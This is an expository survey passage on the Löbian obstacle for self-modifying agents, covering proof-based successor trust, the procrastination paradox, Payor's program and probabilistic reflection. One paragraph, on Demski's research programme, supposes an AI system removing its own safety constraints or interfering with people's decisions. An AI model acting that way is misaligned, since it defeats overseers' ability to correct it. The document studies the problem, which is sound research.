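One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let PA₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let PAₙ₊₁ be PAₙ plus uniform reflection for PAₙ. An agent that reasons in PA₅ can then approve a successor that reasons in PA₄, because PA₅ includes the reflection statements for PA₄ that step 5 requires. That successor can approve one that reasons in PA₃, and so on down to PA₀, where an agent can no longer approve a successor in this way.

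As in Turing's progression, the series can continue past the finite stages. An agent that uses PA_ω can approve a successor that uses PAₙ for any finite n.

| Theory of the first agent | Successors in the longest chain |
|---|---|
| PA₀ | 0 |
| PA₅ | 5 |
| PAₙ | n |
| PA_ω | n + 1, where the first agent chooses n |
| PA_(ω+ω) | m + n + 2, where the first agent chooses m and a later one chooses n |

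Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so each chain ends, whatever ordinal it starts from.

The successors also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which grows new branches after each cut. For each particular height, Peano arithmetic proves that every computable strategy eventually kills every hydra of that height, but it does not prove the single statement that covers all heights. PA₁ proves that statement because Peano arithmetic can prove that it has a proof for each height, and uniform reflection turns this into the general statement. A parent that uses PA₁ can therefore prove a fact about hydras that its successor cannot.

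### Two chains that do not descend

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which no successor falls below a fixed level of strength. They offered them as proofs that such chains of successors are possible, not as designs for a real agent.

One of them starts from a series of theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, in which each Sₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every φ, the axiom "if Sₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". No theory has such axioms about itself. But the theories are all defined the same way, so raising every index in a proof by 1 turns a proof in S₀ into a proof in S₁. S₀ can verify this, so for any statement φ of ordinary arithmetic, it proves that if S₀ proves φ, then S₁ does too, and φ is therefore true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this about itself is inconsistent.

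The repair attaches a condition to each promise:

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, then (if Sₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

The construction assumes that the set theory ZF is consistent. For any particular n, the agent can check the condition by calculation and then use the promise, so an agent with Sₙ can approve a successor with Sₙ₊₁. Converting proofs from S₀ to S₁ no longer works, because raising the indices also raises the n in the condition, and the agent cannot prove that the condition holds for every n.

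To see that S₀ is consistent, suppose that it proves 0 = 1.

1. Some line of that proof is the first false one, and it must be one of the conditional promises. For the promise to be false, its condition must hold for n = 0, and S₁ must prove something false.
2. The same argument applies to the proof in S₁, then to one in S₂, and so on. So the condition holds for every n, which means that ZF is consistent.
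3. T(PA), Peano arithmetic with a compositional truth predicate, can carry out steps 1 and 2. It can also verify the supposed proof of 0 = 1, so it would prove that ZF is consistent.
4. ZF proves everything about numbers that T(PA) proves. ZF would therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

The drawback is that the agent acquires a false belief. If the condition held for every n, the old conversion of proofs would work again and produce a contradiction. S₀ can prove this, so it also proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. S₀ is therefore ω-inconsistent, since it also proves for each particular n that n does not code a contradiction in ZF. This belief can affect what the agent does. An agent told to open the gates eventually could approve a program that searches for a contradiction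 in ZF and opens them when it finds one, because S₀ proves that the search will succeed.

The other construction, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call parametric polymorphism, uses one theory for every generation. It adds to Peano arithmetic a name κ for some number, without any axiom about which number it is. Call the new theory P. For every φ it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and P proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

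Induction on κ shows that P is true of the ordinary numbers for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the axiom holds because its first condition fails. Now suppose everything P proves is true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. Then κ − 1 is n, so everything P proves is true with κ − 1 in place of κ, as the axiom requires.

The agent at the dam now acts only if P proves that the valley will stay dry for the next κ steps. When it considers a successor with the same rule, it knows that the successor will have proved "dry for κ steps" before acting. If κ > 0, the axiom lets the agent conclude that the valley will stay dry for κ − 1 steps after the handover, and the handover adds one more step, for a total of κ. If κ is 0, the agent has nothing to prove. It can therefore approve the successor in both cases, and the successor can approve another in the same way, indefinitely.

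An outside observer can set κ to any number and conclude that the valley stays dry for that long. The agent cannot draw this conclusion, because P contains no information about κ. The method also needs a goal that divides into steps, such as avoiding a flood at each moment. Finally, it is hard to say what believing P would mean for an agent, since κ refers to nothing in its world.

### The procrastination paradox

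Proof reflection for an endless series of successors can fail even without inconsistency. Imagine a series of agents numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, one for each moment. They share the goal that one of them presses a certain button, no matter when. Each agent searches for a long but fixed time for a proof that a later agent will press the button, and presses the button only if it finds none. Suppose each agent's theory contains the promises about the next agent's theory. Agent 0 then reasons as follows.

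1. Agent 1 will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If agent 1 presses it, a later agent than I has pressed it.
3. If agent 1 leaves it alone, agent 1 has proved that an agent after it will press. Whatever agent 1 proves is true, so an agent after it will press.
4. Either way, a later agent will press the button, so I can leave it alone.

Agent 1 reasons the same way about agent 2, agent 2 about agent 3, and so on. Every agent finds its proof, so no agent ever presses the button.

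All these proofs have a false conclusion, though no agent has to derive a contradiction. Agent 0 can calculate that agent 1 does not press, that agent 2 does not press, and so on for each later agent, but it has also proved that one of them will. Its theory is therefore ω-inconsistent. The conditional series S₀, S₁, S₂ has this problem because each agent in it can verify its own condition and so has every promise that step 3 requires.

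In a descending chain, the last agent has no successor to rely on, so it presses the button. If the agents use P, one of them also presses it. If none did, each would have proved in P that a later agent will press it. That sentence does not mention κ, and everything P proves about the ordinary numbers is true, so a later agent would press it, contradicting the assumption that none did.

One can object that no real agent has infinitely many successors, and that a goal with no deadline is strange. If pressing the button is worth half as much with each moment of delay, agent 0 should press it at once. Such discounting removes the paradox for goals in which the distant future counts for little. But some goals are not obviously like that, and a person sees immediately that passing the task on forever leaves it undone. A proof system that allows each step of the delay misses this easy piece of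 reasoning.

### Payor's program

In May 2025 James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* returned to the obstacle, with an example he adapted from an earlier online discussion. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a program Y, whose source code it is given, as its successor. The designers want every program in every chain of successors to accept the chocolate, and the original program to accept as many suitable successors as possible.

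Call a program X good if, in every finite chain that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next, all the programs take the chocolate. The natural design is a program B that takes the chocolate, and that accepts a program Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, B is good but does not accept itself.

1. B accepts itself only if T proves "B is good".
2. B is good exactly when it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. So T would have to prove, for every Y, that □(Y is good) → Y is good.
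3. Let Y be a program that refuses the chocolate. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that Y is good.
4. T also proves that Y is not good, so T would be inconsistent.

Payor's change is to ask for future proofs of safety instead of safety itself. Call X good* if X takes the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, T proves that Y is good*. The definition mentions itself only inside "T proves", so the diagonal lemma supplies a formula for it. The new program, B*, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good*. For B* to be good*, the following must hold for every Y:

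if □(Y is good*), then □(Y is good*).

This is trivial, so T proves that B* is good*, and B* accepts itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already rejected a similar-looking definition, which counts an action as acceptable if it is safe *or* T proves it acceptable. That makes "if T proves it acceptable, it is acceptable" true by definition for every action, and by Löb's theorem T then proves every action acceptable, including unsafe ones. Payor's definition uses "and" instead of "or", so a program that refuses the chocolate can never be good*.

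An observer who knows that T is sound can conclude that a good* agent is also good. B* takes the chocolate. If it accepts Y, T has proved that Y is good*, so Y is good* and takes the chocolate too, and the same reasoning applies to each later successor. B* cannot use this argument, because each step infers that a statement is true from the fact that T proves it. B* has changed what it demands of a successor but still lacks the promises. This resembles Artemov's selector proofs, which show that each case has a proof without asserting what all those proofs prove together.

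For the same reason, B*'s approval of itself is no evidence that B* is safe. The trivial step above works for any theory T, even an unsound one. Let T be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", and let Y be a program that accepts no successors and takes the chocolate only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. T proves that Y is good*, so B* accepts Y, and Y refuses the chocolate. The designers have to know that T is sound before they install it.

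If T is sound, the change is an improvement, because B* accepts B as well as every successor that B would accept. In the comments, a reader suspected that B* would trust exact copies of itself but not variants, since a self-referential definition like that of good* might have many different solutions. The reader then withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent.

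Payor calls the method brittle and gives an example of a program that B* wrongly rejects. The program accepts a successor when it finds a proof that a proof of the successor's goodness exists. To approve this program, B* would have to infer "T proves it" from "T proves that T proves it", which Löb's theorem also blocks. The method works when the successor looks for proofs in exactly the way B* is designed to handle. Payor suspects that the obstacle comes from using one proof of fixed length to show that proofs of every length can be trusted, and that a better theory would keep track of those lengths. He also notes that someone had proposed the basic idea online 13 years earlier.

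### Using a proof system and believing in it

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers argues that a formal agent can rely on its own reasoning without proving it sound, as people do every day, and that the obstacle then disappears. Proofs manipulate symbols, and whether their conclusions are true depends on what the symbols stand for. A chess program whose rules omit castling may reason without error and still be wrong about the game. No proof within the program's logic could rule this out, so an agent that acts on its reasoning must already assume that its logic L fits the world. Rogers calls this assumption a metalogical belief. The belief applies to proofs in L from any source, so the agent can accept a successor's proofs as readily as its own. If experience shows that the logic does not fit, the agent should revise the logic or the meanings of its symbols.

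Abram Demski, a researcher who works on tiling agents, disputed this in the comments. If the agent states its belief as an axiom, "L is sound", it now reasons in a larger system L′. It can trust agents that use L but not agents that use L′, including itself, so the descending chain returns. (Rogers had written that adding such an axiom would make the system inconsistent, but he accepted Demski's correction that this happens only if the axiom also covers the enlarged system.) Demski also asked how the agent would use the belief if it were not an axiom. The agent in the 2013 paper builds a successor only after proving that this is safe, and a belief that appears in no proof cannot help it do so.

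Rogers replied that the mathematics is correct but rests on a poor definition of trust, since any sensible definition should allow an agent to trust itself. Rogers defined trusting another agent as accepting its proofs in L, and considered it a separate problem whether that agent acts on them as promised. Demski answered that trust, in this setting, means being willing to leave an important task to someone else. He distinguished the logic an agent uses "in its bones" from the logic it would endorse if asked, and argued that by Löb's theorem a purely logical agent must use more than it endorses.

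Years later Demski partly conceded the point, writing that he had been "wrong and silly" to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, since the original paper claims only that Löb's theorem *seems* to present one.

Rogers is right about finished proofs. An agent can let a faster machine search for proofs, then check what comes back and act on it, without needing a guarantee about proofs it has not seen. Another reader suggested building a whole agent this way, by placing a proof checker around each successor. Designers who trust L can also give the parent a rule that permits any successor that acts only on proofs in L. The justification for that rule then comes from the designers' own reasoning, as it did for B*. But the agent cannot find the rule for itself under the 2013 conditions, or extend it to a successor whose reasoning the designers did not foresee. For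 that it has to judge another reasoner on general grounds, and the objection gives it no method.

### When one learner can trust another

Demski has since moved away from proofs. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for participants in a research programme in early 2025, he says a set of properties tiles if agents with those properties will not remove them when they can modify themselves or their successors. He describes tiling as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. That question covers an AI system that considers changing its own safety constraints, people who have to decide whether to rely on an AI system, and an AI system that could interfere with people's decisions. Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still pursuing it. He published another update on the project in January 2026.

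Demski has bounded agents in mind. They cannot run every computation to the end, so they are uncertain even about mathematical facts, and they cannot predict in detail what a more capable agent will do. Trusting another agent is easy when one can foresee everything it does, but that is unrealistic. Demski would like theorems that hold for bounded agents and also for people who are unsure of their own values. He says the results so far are a long way from yielding practical advice.

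In a reply under the post, he explained that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. It now seems better to him to prove that the whole system has certain properties and will keep them than to prove a safety condition for every action. He expects results about probabilities to be strong enough for this, and to depend on less suspicious-looking constructions than the ones that get around Löb's theorem.

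## Probabilities for one's own sentences, from 2013

While Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were working on agents that act on proofs, Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested using probabilities. A consistent language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it might contain a function that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about the function itself. Christiano took the idea to a week-long workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky recalls that the participants proved one version after another unworkable, then found a promising one a day after the workshop was due to end. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wrote up the work as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*.

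MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. It also quotes the paper's objection that Kripke's approach leaves many useful sentences about self-reference undefined, along with the paradoxes. An agent that gives such a sentence a probability of 0.9 or 0.2 still has some information about it.

### Coherent probabilities

A probability function P gives each sentence a number. P is coherent if there is a way to spread a total weight of 1 over the models of the language so that P(φ) is always the weight of the models in which φ is true. The blog post *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* lists three conditions that are meant to amount to the same thing:

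- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
- Every logical truth has probability 1.
- Every contradiction has probability 0.

Readers of the post noticed that these conditions do not obviously give "A and B" the same probability as "B and A". Requiring logically equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities fixes this and makes the third condition redundant.

One can recover the weights from the conditions by building a theory at random. One goes through a list of all sentences, and whenever the earlier choices leave a sentence undecided, one adds either the sentence, with the probability P gives it conditional on those choices, or its negation. The result is a consistent theory that settles every sentence and contains φ with probability P(φ). Every consistent theory has a model, so these probabilities supply the weights.

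Let T again be the agent's theory. From here on, "coherent" also means that every theorem of T has probability 1. This is demanding because Peano arithmetic settles every digit of π, so a coherent function must give probability 0 or 1 to the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7. Only sentences that T neither proves nor refutes can have probabilities in between.

### Why exact self-knowledge fails

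The agent's language now includes a symbol for the agent's own probabilities. P(φ) is the number that the probability function assigns to φ, and P(⌜φ⌝) is the term that refers to that number in the agent's sentences. Coherence alone does not make the two agree, because a coherent function could assign probability 1 to φ and probability 0 to the sentence "P(⌜φ⌝) = 1".

The natural requirement is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

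a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent function meets it. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G for which T proves

G if and only if P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

1. Suppose that P(G) is below 1. By the requirement, the agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 1. That is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose that P(G) is 1. Then the agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 1. By the requirement in the other direction, P(G) is below 1, another contradiction.

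### Probabilistic reflection

Christiano and his colleagues kept only one direction, which is probabilistic reflection:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

An agent that gives φ probability 0.7 is then certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7. A coherent function is reflective if it satisfies this principle.

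Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The general form is a sentence G equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < p, where p is above 0 and at most 1.

| Suppose P(G) is | Then the agent is certain that | So P(G) must be |
|---|---|---|
| below p | P(⌜G⌝) < p, which is G | 1 |
| above p | P(⌜G⌝) > p, which implies "not G" | 0 |
| exactly p | P(⌜G⌝) is within any given margin of p | not determined by reflection |

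The suppositions in the first two rows lead to contradictions, so P(G) must be p. When p is 0.3, the agent is certain that its probability for G is above 0.2999 and below 0.30001. It gives probability 0.3 to that value being slightly under 0.3, and probability 0.7 to it being 0.3 or slightly over. The statement "P(⌜G⌝) = 0.3" is correct, but it implies that G is false, so the agent can give it a probability of at most 0.7. In general, the agent can put arbitrarily narrow bounds on its own probabilities, but it cannot always assert their exact values.

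In Łukasiewicz logic, "this sentence has a value below 0.5" had no consistent value, because the statement about its value had to be completely true or false. Here the statement about the probability can itself have an intermediate probability. The case p = 0.5 also shows that a reflective function cannot assign only the values 0 and 1, so it is not simply a truth predicate.

### The existence proof

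Every threshold sentence has a suitable probability on its own, but the probabilities of all the sentences in the language must also be consistent with one another. A fixed-point argument proves that this is possible.

1. Treat each coherent function as a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and let A be the set of these points. A is not empty: choose a model of T, and give probability 1 to every sentence true in it and 0 to the rest. A is convex, because mixing two coherent functions in any proportion gives another. A is also compact, meaning that every infinite sequence of points in A has a subsequence that closes in on a point of A.
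2. For any function P in A, list all the correct statements about it of the form a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b.
3. Let f(P) be the set of functions in A that give probability 1 to every statement on the list.
4. f(P) is never empty. Take a model of T with enough numbers in it, and let the symbol P stand for the function P. Every statement on the list is true in this model, so the function that gives 1 to the model's truths and 0 to its falsehoods belongs to f(P). Like A, f(P) is convex.
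5. Suppose that the functions P₁, P₂, ... close in on P, that Q₁, Q₂, ... close in on Q, and that each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ). If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b from some n on. From there on Qₙ gives probability 1 to the corresponding statement, and therefore so does Q. So Q belongs to f(P).
6. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that assign a whole set to each point. In a version for infinitely many coordinates, it implies that some P belongs to f(P). This P gives probability 1 to every correct statement on the list about itself, so it is reflective.

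Step 5 depends on the strict inequalities. If Pₙ(φ) approaches 0.3 from above, "P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ 0.3" is true for the limit but for none of the functions approaching it. Replacing < with ≤ in the reflection principle would also bring back the paradox. An agent that gave the 30% sentence a probability of exactly 0.3 would be certain that its probability was at least 0.3, and so would have to reject the sentence.

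Step 4 works because the axioms of T do not mention P. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* pointed out that this requirement excludes, for instance, set-theoretic axioms for formulas that contain P. The reader suggested the weaker condition that T be consistent with every list step 2 could produce, and was told that this looked workable.

### How much a self-report means

Demski objected that the implication in the reflection principle runs only one way. Many theories of truth keep either capture or release and give up the other, and reflection looked to him like capture alone. He asked what would stop an agent from satisfying it trivially by giving probability 1 to every statement about its own probabilities.

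Christiano answered that coherence stops it. An agent cannot be certain both that P(⌜φ⌝) is below 0.5 and that it is above 0.5. A converse therefore follows from reflection:

if P(a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To see why, suppose that P(φ) is above b. By reflection, the agent is certain that P(⌜φ⌝) is above b, so it gives probability 0 to the claim that P(⌜φ⌝) lies between a and b. The same argument works if P(φ) is below a. The agent can therefore give positive probability to a false report of this kind only when P(φ) equals a or b. Demski accepted this and observed that the agent asserts slightly too many statements with <. Christiano agreed and added that it asserts slightly too few with ≤. He would have preferred exact statements but thought the inexactness mattered little, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

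The reply settles the question about reports of probabilities, but the agent can still be certain of a false sentence. When p = 1, G is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. The agent gives G probability 1, so it is certain that its probability for G is below 1, when that probability is in fact 1.

An agent might still promise, for each sentence, "if I am certain of φ, then φ":

P(⌜φ⌝) = 1 → φ.

A reflective agent is certain of every such promise. If P(φ) is 1, the promise follows from φ, so it also has probability 1. If P(φ) is below 1, the agent is certain that P(⌜φ⌝) < 1, and the promise holds because its condition fails. This is the second strength of self-certification, with "certain" in place of "provable". It is consistent with Montague's theorem because the agent lacks the exact form of the first strength. When the agent is certain of φ, it is certain that its probability for φ exceeds 0.99,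 0.999 and so on, but not always that it equals 1.

The promises are less useful than they look. The promise for G is false, because the agent is certain of G but G is false. If the agent is not certain of a sentence, it cannot use the promise for that sentence to learn whether the sentence is true.

### Errors smaller than any fraction

Reflection permits only an infinitesimal error. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with a sentence Z that is equivalent to P(⌜Z⌝) = 0.

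1. Suppose that P(Z) is above 1/n for some n. Then the agent is certain that P(⌜Z⌝) is above 1/n, so it is certain that Z is false, which contradicts the supposition. So P(Z) is 0.
2. The agent is therefore certain of "not Z", which means it is certain that P(⌜Z⌝) is not 0.
3. By reflection, it is also certain that P(⌜Z⌝) is below 1/2, below 1/3, below 1/4 and so on.

All the probability must therefore be on non-standard models, in which P(⌜Z⌝) is an infinitesimal. If T proves that every positive number is larger than some fraction 1/n, the agent is certain that P(⌜Z⌝) is larger than some 1/n, but for each particular n it is also certain that P(⌜Z⌝) is not larger than 1/n. The sentences it is certain of are then ω-inconsistent.

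A related construction shows that the weight can't be concentrated on a few models. For any sentence φ with positive probability, choose p between one third and two thirds of P(φ), and let S be equivalent to "φ, and P(⌜φ and S⌝) < p". The argument in the threshold table shows that "φ and S" has probability p, so S divides the weight of φ into two parts, each at most two thirds of it. Repeating the division shows that every complete theory has probability 0.

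### Can the agent believe in its own reflection?

So far, only an outside observer has stated the reflection principle in general. Let R be the sentence in the agent's own language that P is coherent and that, for all φ, a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1. The *Walkthrough* reports that the 2013 paper derives a contradiction from assuming that a reflective agent is certain of its own reflection principle. Christiano added in the comments that the general statement gets probability 0, although each correct statement a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b gets probability 1.

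The post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that no reflective function gives R a positive probability. A short proof needs only the sentence G, which is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

1. A reflective agent gives G probability 1, as the threshold table shows.
2. The argument for step 1 uses only coherence and reflection, so T can repeat it with R as a premise. T proves: if R, then P(⌜G⌝) = 1.
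3. P(⌜G⌝) = 1 implies "not G". So T proves that R implies "not G".
4. The agent gives "not G" probability 0, so it gives R probability 0 too.

The post's author had hoped to give R a small positive probability and condition on it repeatedly, so that the agent would come to trust itself as it would a hypothesis supported by growing evidence. But R has probability 0, which conditioning cannot raise. The post also states that a coherent function can be certain of its own coherence and of the general reflection principle if it isn't actually reflective. So an agent of this kind can describe its probabilities correctly or be certain that it always does, but not both.

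Allowing an explicit margin of error ε might help. A principle with such a margin already follows from reflection for one sentence at a time. A contributor to the discussion recalled a proof by Christiano that the general version fails when ε is small enough, but someone replied that the argument needed checking and might rule out only a slightly stronger principle.

Of the three strengths, the agent has the promises and, up to any margin, the single certificates, but it rejects the closest substitute for "everything I output is true". The paper concludes that Tarski's result is partly an artefact of demanding infinite precision. That is a fair description of the threshold sentences, but it fits the general principle less well, because there the agent makes a large error by giving probability 0 to a true statement about itself.

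### No program can calculate it

Kakutani's theorem shows that a reflective function exists but gives no method for finding one. No program can calculate one, because no program can give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a value above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a value below 1/2. Suppose a program could, and let D be a sentence equivalent to "this program does not give D a value above 1/2". Peano arithmetic can verify the program's calculation for D. If the value is above 1/2, Peano arithmetic refutes D, so the value should have been below 1/2. Otherwise, Peano arithmetic proves D, so the value should have been above 1/2. The later logical inductors of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) are computable but reach coherence only in the limit. Their probabilities for a series of threshold sentences converge on p.

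One early reader suspected that the paper had introduced a metalanguage without noticing, because P is a new symbol and the paper doesn't show that the language can define the function P stands for. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* answers this with a reflective function defined by a formula of arithmetic. A machine could calculate the function's values if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether any given program ever stops.

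The difficulty is that T might prove something about the defined function that conflicts with reflection. The construction prevents this as follows.

1. Search for a proof in T that rules out some finite pattern of values for the function. If there is one, output values that fit that pattern.
2. If there is none, output the values of a reflective function.

If T proved that the function does not follow some pattern, T could also prove that the function does follow it, and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the search fails and the function is reflective. But T can then prove almost nothing about the function's values.

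Another problem arises if T is strong enough to carry out this argument. T then proves "if T is consistent, R holds" for the defined function. Since the function gives R probability 0, it must also give probability 0 to the consistency of T. The agent is then certain of every theorem of T and also certain that T proves 0 = 1. A reply to the post argues that an agent can manage with a theory that proves little about its probabilities, because it can learn about them by observation, as long as it has no unshakeable false beliefs about itself. Certainty that T is inconsistent is close to such a belief.

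### Deciding and postponing

Yudkowsky cautioned in 2013 that the result did not yet remove the Löbian obstacle, because nobody had described a self-modifying agent that used it. Two test cases went badly.

The first is the procrastination paradox, in which each agent in an endless series leaves pressing a button to its successors. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions a technical report by Benja Fallenstein on procrastination in probabilistic logic, and *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* confirms that Christiano's logic fails this test. The failure appears, for example, if agent i presses the button exactly when P gives a probability below 0.99 to Bᵢ, the sentence "an agent after i presses the button".

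1. Suppose that P(Bᵢ) is below 0.99. Bᵢ₊₁ implies Bᵢ, so P(Bᵢ₊₁) is below 0.99 too.
2. By reflection, P gives probability 1 to "P(⌜Bᵢ₊₁⌝) < 0.99", and so to "agent i + 1 presses the button".
3. That implies Bᵢ, so P(Bᵢ) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.

So P(Bᵢ) is at least 0.99 for every i, and no agent ever presses the button. The same happens with any other threshold above 0, so requiring a high probability instead of certainty doesn't prevent the procrastination.

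In the second case, an agent chooses once between two options. Let G be equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.1, so that P(G) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth 9 on average, while option B pays 5. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described a reflective probability function that leads the agent to pick B if it judges each option by its probabilities conditional on choosing that option. The function gives the choice of A probability 0, which the agent, in describing itself, can treat as an infinitesimal probability. Reflection does not restrict what holds conditional on such an event, so the agent can believe that if it chose A, G would probably be true. It then chooses B, which is consistent with the low probability it gave to choosing A. Coherence and reflection permit both this function and better ones, so designers would need a further principle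 to choose between them.

### Caie: should a rational agent be incoherent?

Philosophers reached the same threshold sentences by asking which credences, or degrees of belief, a rational person should have. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie considered a sentence C equivalent to "my credence in C is below 0.5". A coherent person who gives C credence 0.5 should notice by introspection that this credence is not below 0.5, and conclude that C is false. Christiano's agent avoids that conclusion by being slightly unsure of its exact credence. Caie held instead that we might have to give up coherence.

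He supported this with an argument from accuracy. Philosophers often defend coherence by showing that incoherent credences are needlessly far from the truth. One standard penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the difference between a credence and 1 if the sentence is true, or 0 if it is false. Unlike most sentences, C has a truth value that depends on the credence in it.

| Credence in C | Credence in "not C" | C is | Total penalty |
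|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | true | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | false | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The third row shows the lowest penalty a coherent person can get. The two credences in the last row are incoherent because they add up to 1.5, yet their penalty is half as large. If rationality requires the most accurate credences available, it seems to require incoherence here.

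The philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that the same standard would also require much stranger things, such as giving up certainty in simple logical truths. To construct such a case, let S be equivalent to "my credence in S is below 0.5, and I am completely certain that 0 = 0". Someone who is certain that 0 = 0 cannot get the penalty for S below 0.25. Someone who lowers their credence in 0 = 0 to 0.99 makes S false, whatever their credence in S. They can then give S credence 0, for a total penalty of only 0.0001.

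The dispute is about whether adopting a credence should count as an action, judged by all its effects. If it should, Caie's conclusion is hard to avoid, but it can also be rational to doubt that 0 = 0. If credences should instead follow the evidence about a world that one takes as given, the last row is no longer appealing, because a person reaches it partly by changing what is true. The second view is more natural for an agent that certifies its outputs, since we don't want the agent to improve its certificates by changing what they describe.

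### Campbell-Moore: a range instead of a number

In *How to express self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore applies Kripke's construction to probability, building on Volker Halbach and Philip Welch's use of it for necessity. She starts with a set of possible worlds, each of which fixes the ordinary facts. At each world, the agent distributes a total weight of 1 over the worlds it considers possible.

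The construction begins with every sentence about truth or probability unsettled. "The probability of φ is at least r" becomes true once the worlds where φ is already true have a weight of at least r. "The probability of φ is at most r" becomes true once the worlds where φ is already false have a weight of at least 1 − r. Later stages never change a truth value that has been assigned, so the process ends at a fixed point.

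Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight. The agent gives a weight of 1/2 to each of two worlds, heads and tails. Let H be "the coin shows heads" and let λ be the liar sentence, which stays undefined in both worlds.

| Sentence | At heads | At tails | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | true | false | exactly 1/2 |
| H or λ | true | undefined | between 1/2 and 1 |
| H and λ | undefined | false | between 0 and 1/2 |
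| λ | undefined | undefined | between 0 and 1 |
| λ or not λ | undefined | undefined | between 0 and 1 |

The agent can assert only that the probability of λ is at least 0 and at most 1, not that it is above 0 or that it is below 1. The threshold sentence C has the same range in this example, because the agent would have to settle C before it could settle whether C's probability is below 1/2.

The last row shows what the approach gives up. "λ or not λ" is a truth of classical logic, so every coherent function gives it probability 1. In exchange, ordinary sentences keep precise probabilities, and the agent has no infinitesimal errors to hide. The worlds can contain only the standard numbers.

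Campbell-Moore also changes how an agent should state its knowledge of its own probabilities. The usual principle is "if my probability for φ is not at least r, then I am certain that it is not". This leads back to the paradox for a sentence like C, at least if one reads the fixed point classically and counts every undefined statement as failing. Following Johannes Stern, she adds a truth predicate, so that the principle becomes "if it is *true* that my probability for φ is not at least r, then I am certain that it is not". C does not meet this condition, because the fixed point leaves the statement about C's probability undefined. H meets the condition whenever it should, as long as the agent gives all its weight to worlds where it has the same probabilities.

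An agent with this semantics can report a precise probability for "2 + 2 = 4 is true" and for the claim that this sentence has that probability. But the semantics has the same revenge problem as Kripke's theory. No range of probabilities would fit a sentence stating that its own probability is undefined or below 1/2, so the agent's language must be unable to express such a sentence.

### Axioms in classical logic

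*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) looks for axioms instead of a particular function or set of worlds, and keeps classical logic throughout. It writes Pr(φ, r) for "the probability of φ is r". The basic theory, RKf, is deliberately minimal. Its probabilities add up in the usual way, and it has necessitation, which lets an agent that has proved φ also prove Pr(φ, 1), even when φ is itself about probability.

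Even this theory leaves little room for additions. It seems harmless to add that whoever is certain of φ is certain of being certain:

Pr(φ, 1) → Pr(Pr(φ, 1), 1).

*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* shows that RKf with this scheme is inconsistent. Let λ now be a probabilistic liar, equivalent to "not Pr(λ, 1)".

1. The equivalence yields Pr(λ, 1) → not λ. By necessitation, this conditional has probability 1.
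2. If a conditional and its first half both have probability 1, so does its second half. So Pr(Pr(λ, 1), 1) → Pr(not λ, 1).
3. The new scheme gives Pr(λ, 1) → Pr(Pr(λ, 1), 1). Together with step 2, this gives Pr(λ, 1) → Pr(not λ, 1).
4. A sentence and its negation cannot both have probability 1. So λ does not have probability 1, which is λ itself.
5. The agent has now proved λ. By necessitation λ has probability 1, which contradicts step 4.

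This is Gödel's second theorem in another form. Necessitation, the principle in step 2 and the new scheme are the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3, with "certain" in place of "provable". A consistent theory that satisfies all three cannot prove its own consistency. The laws of probability already include the corresponding statement, that 0 = 1 does not have probability 1.

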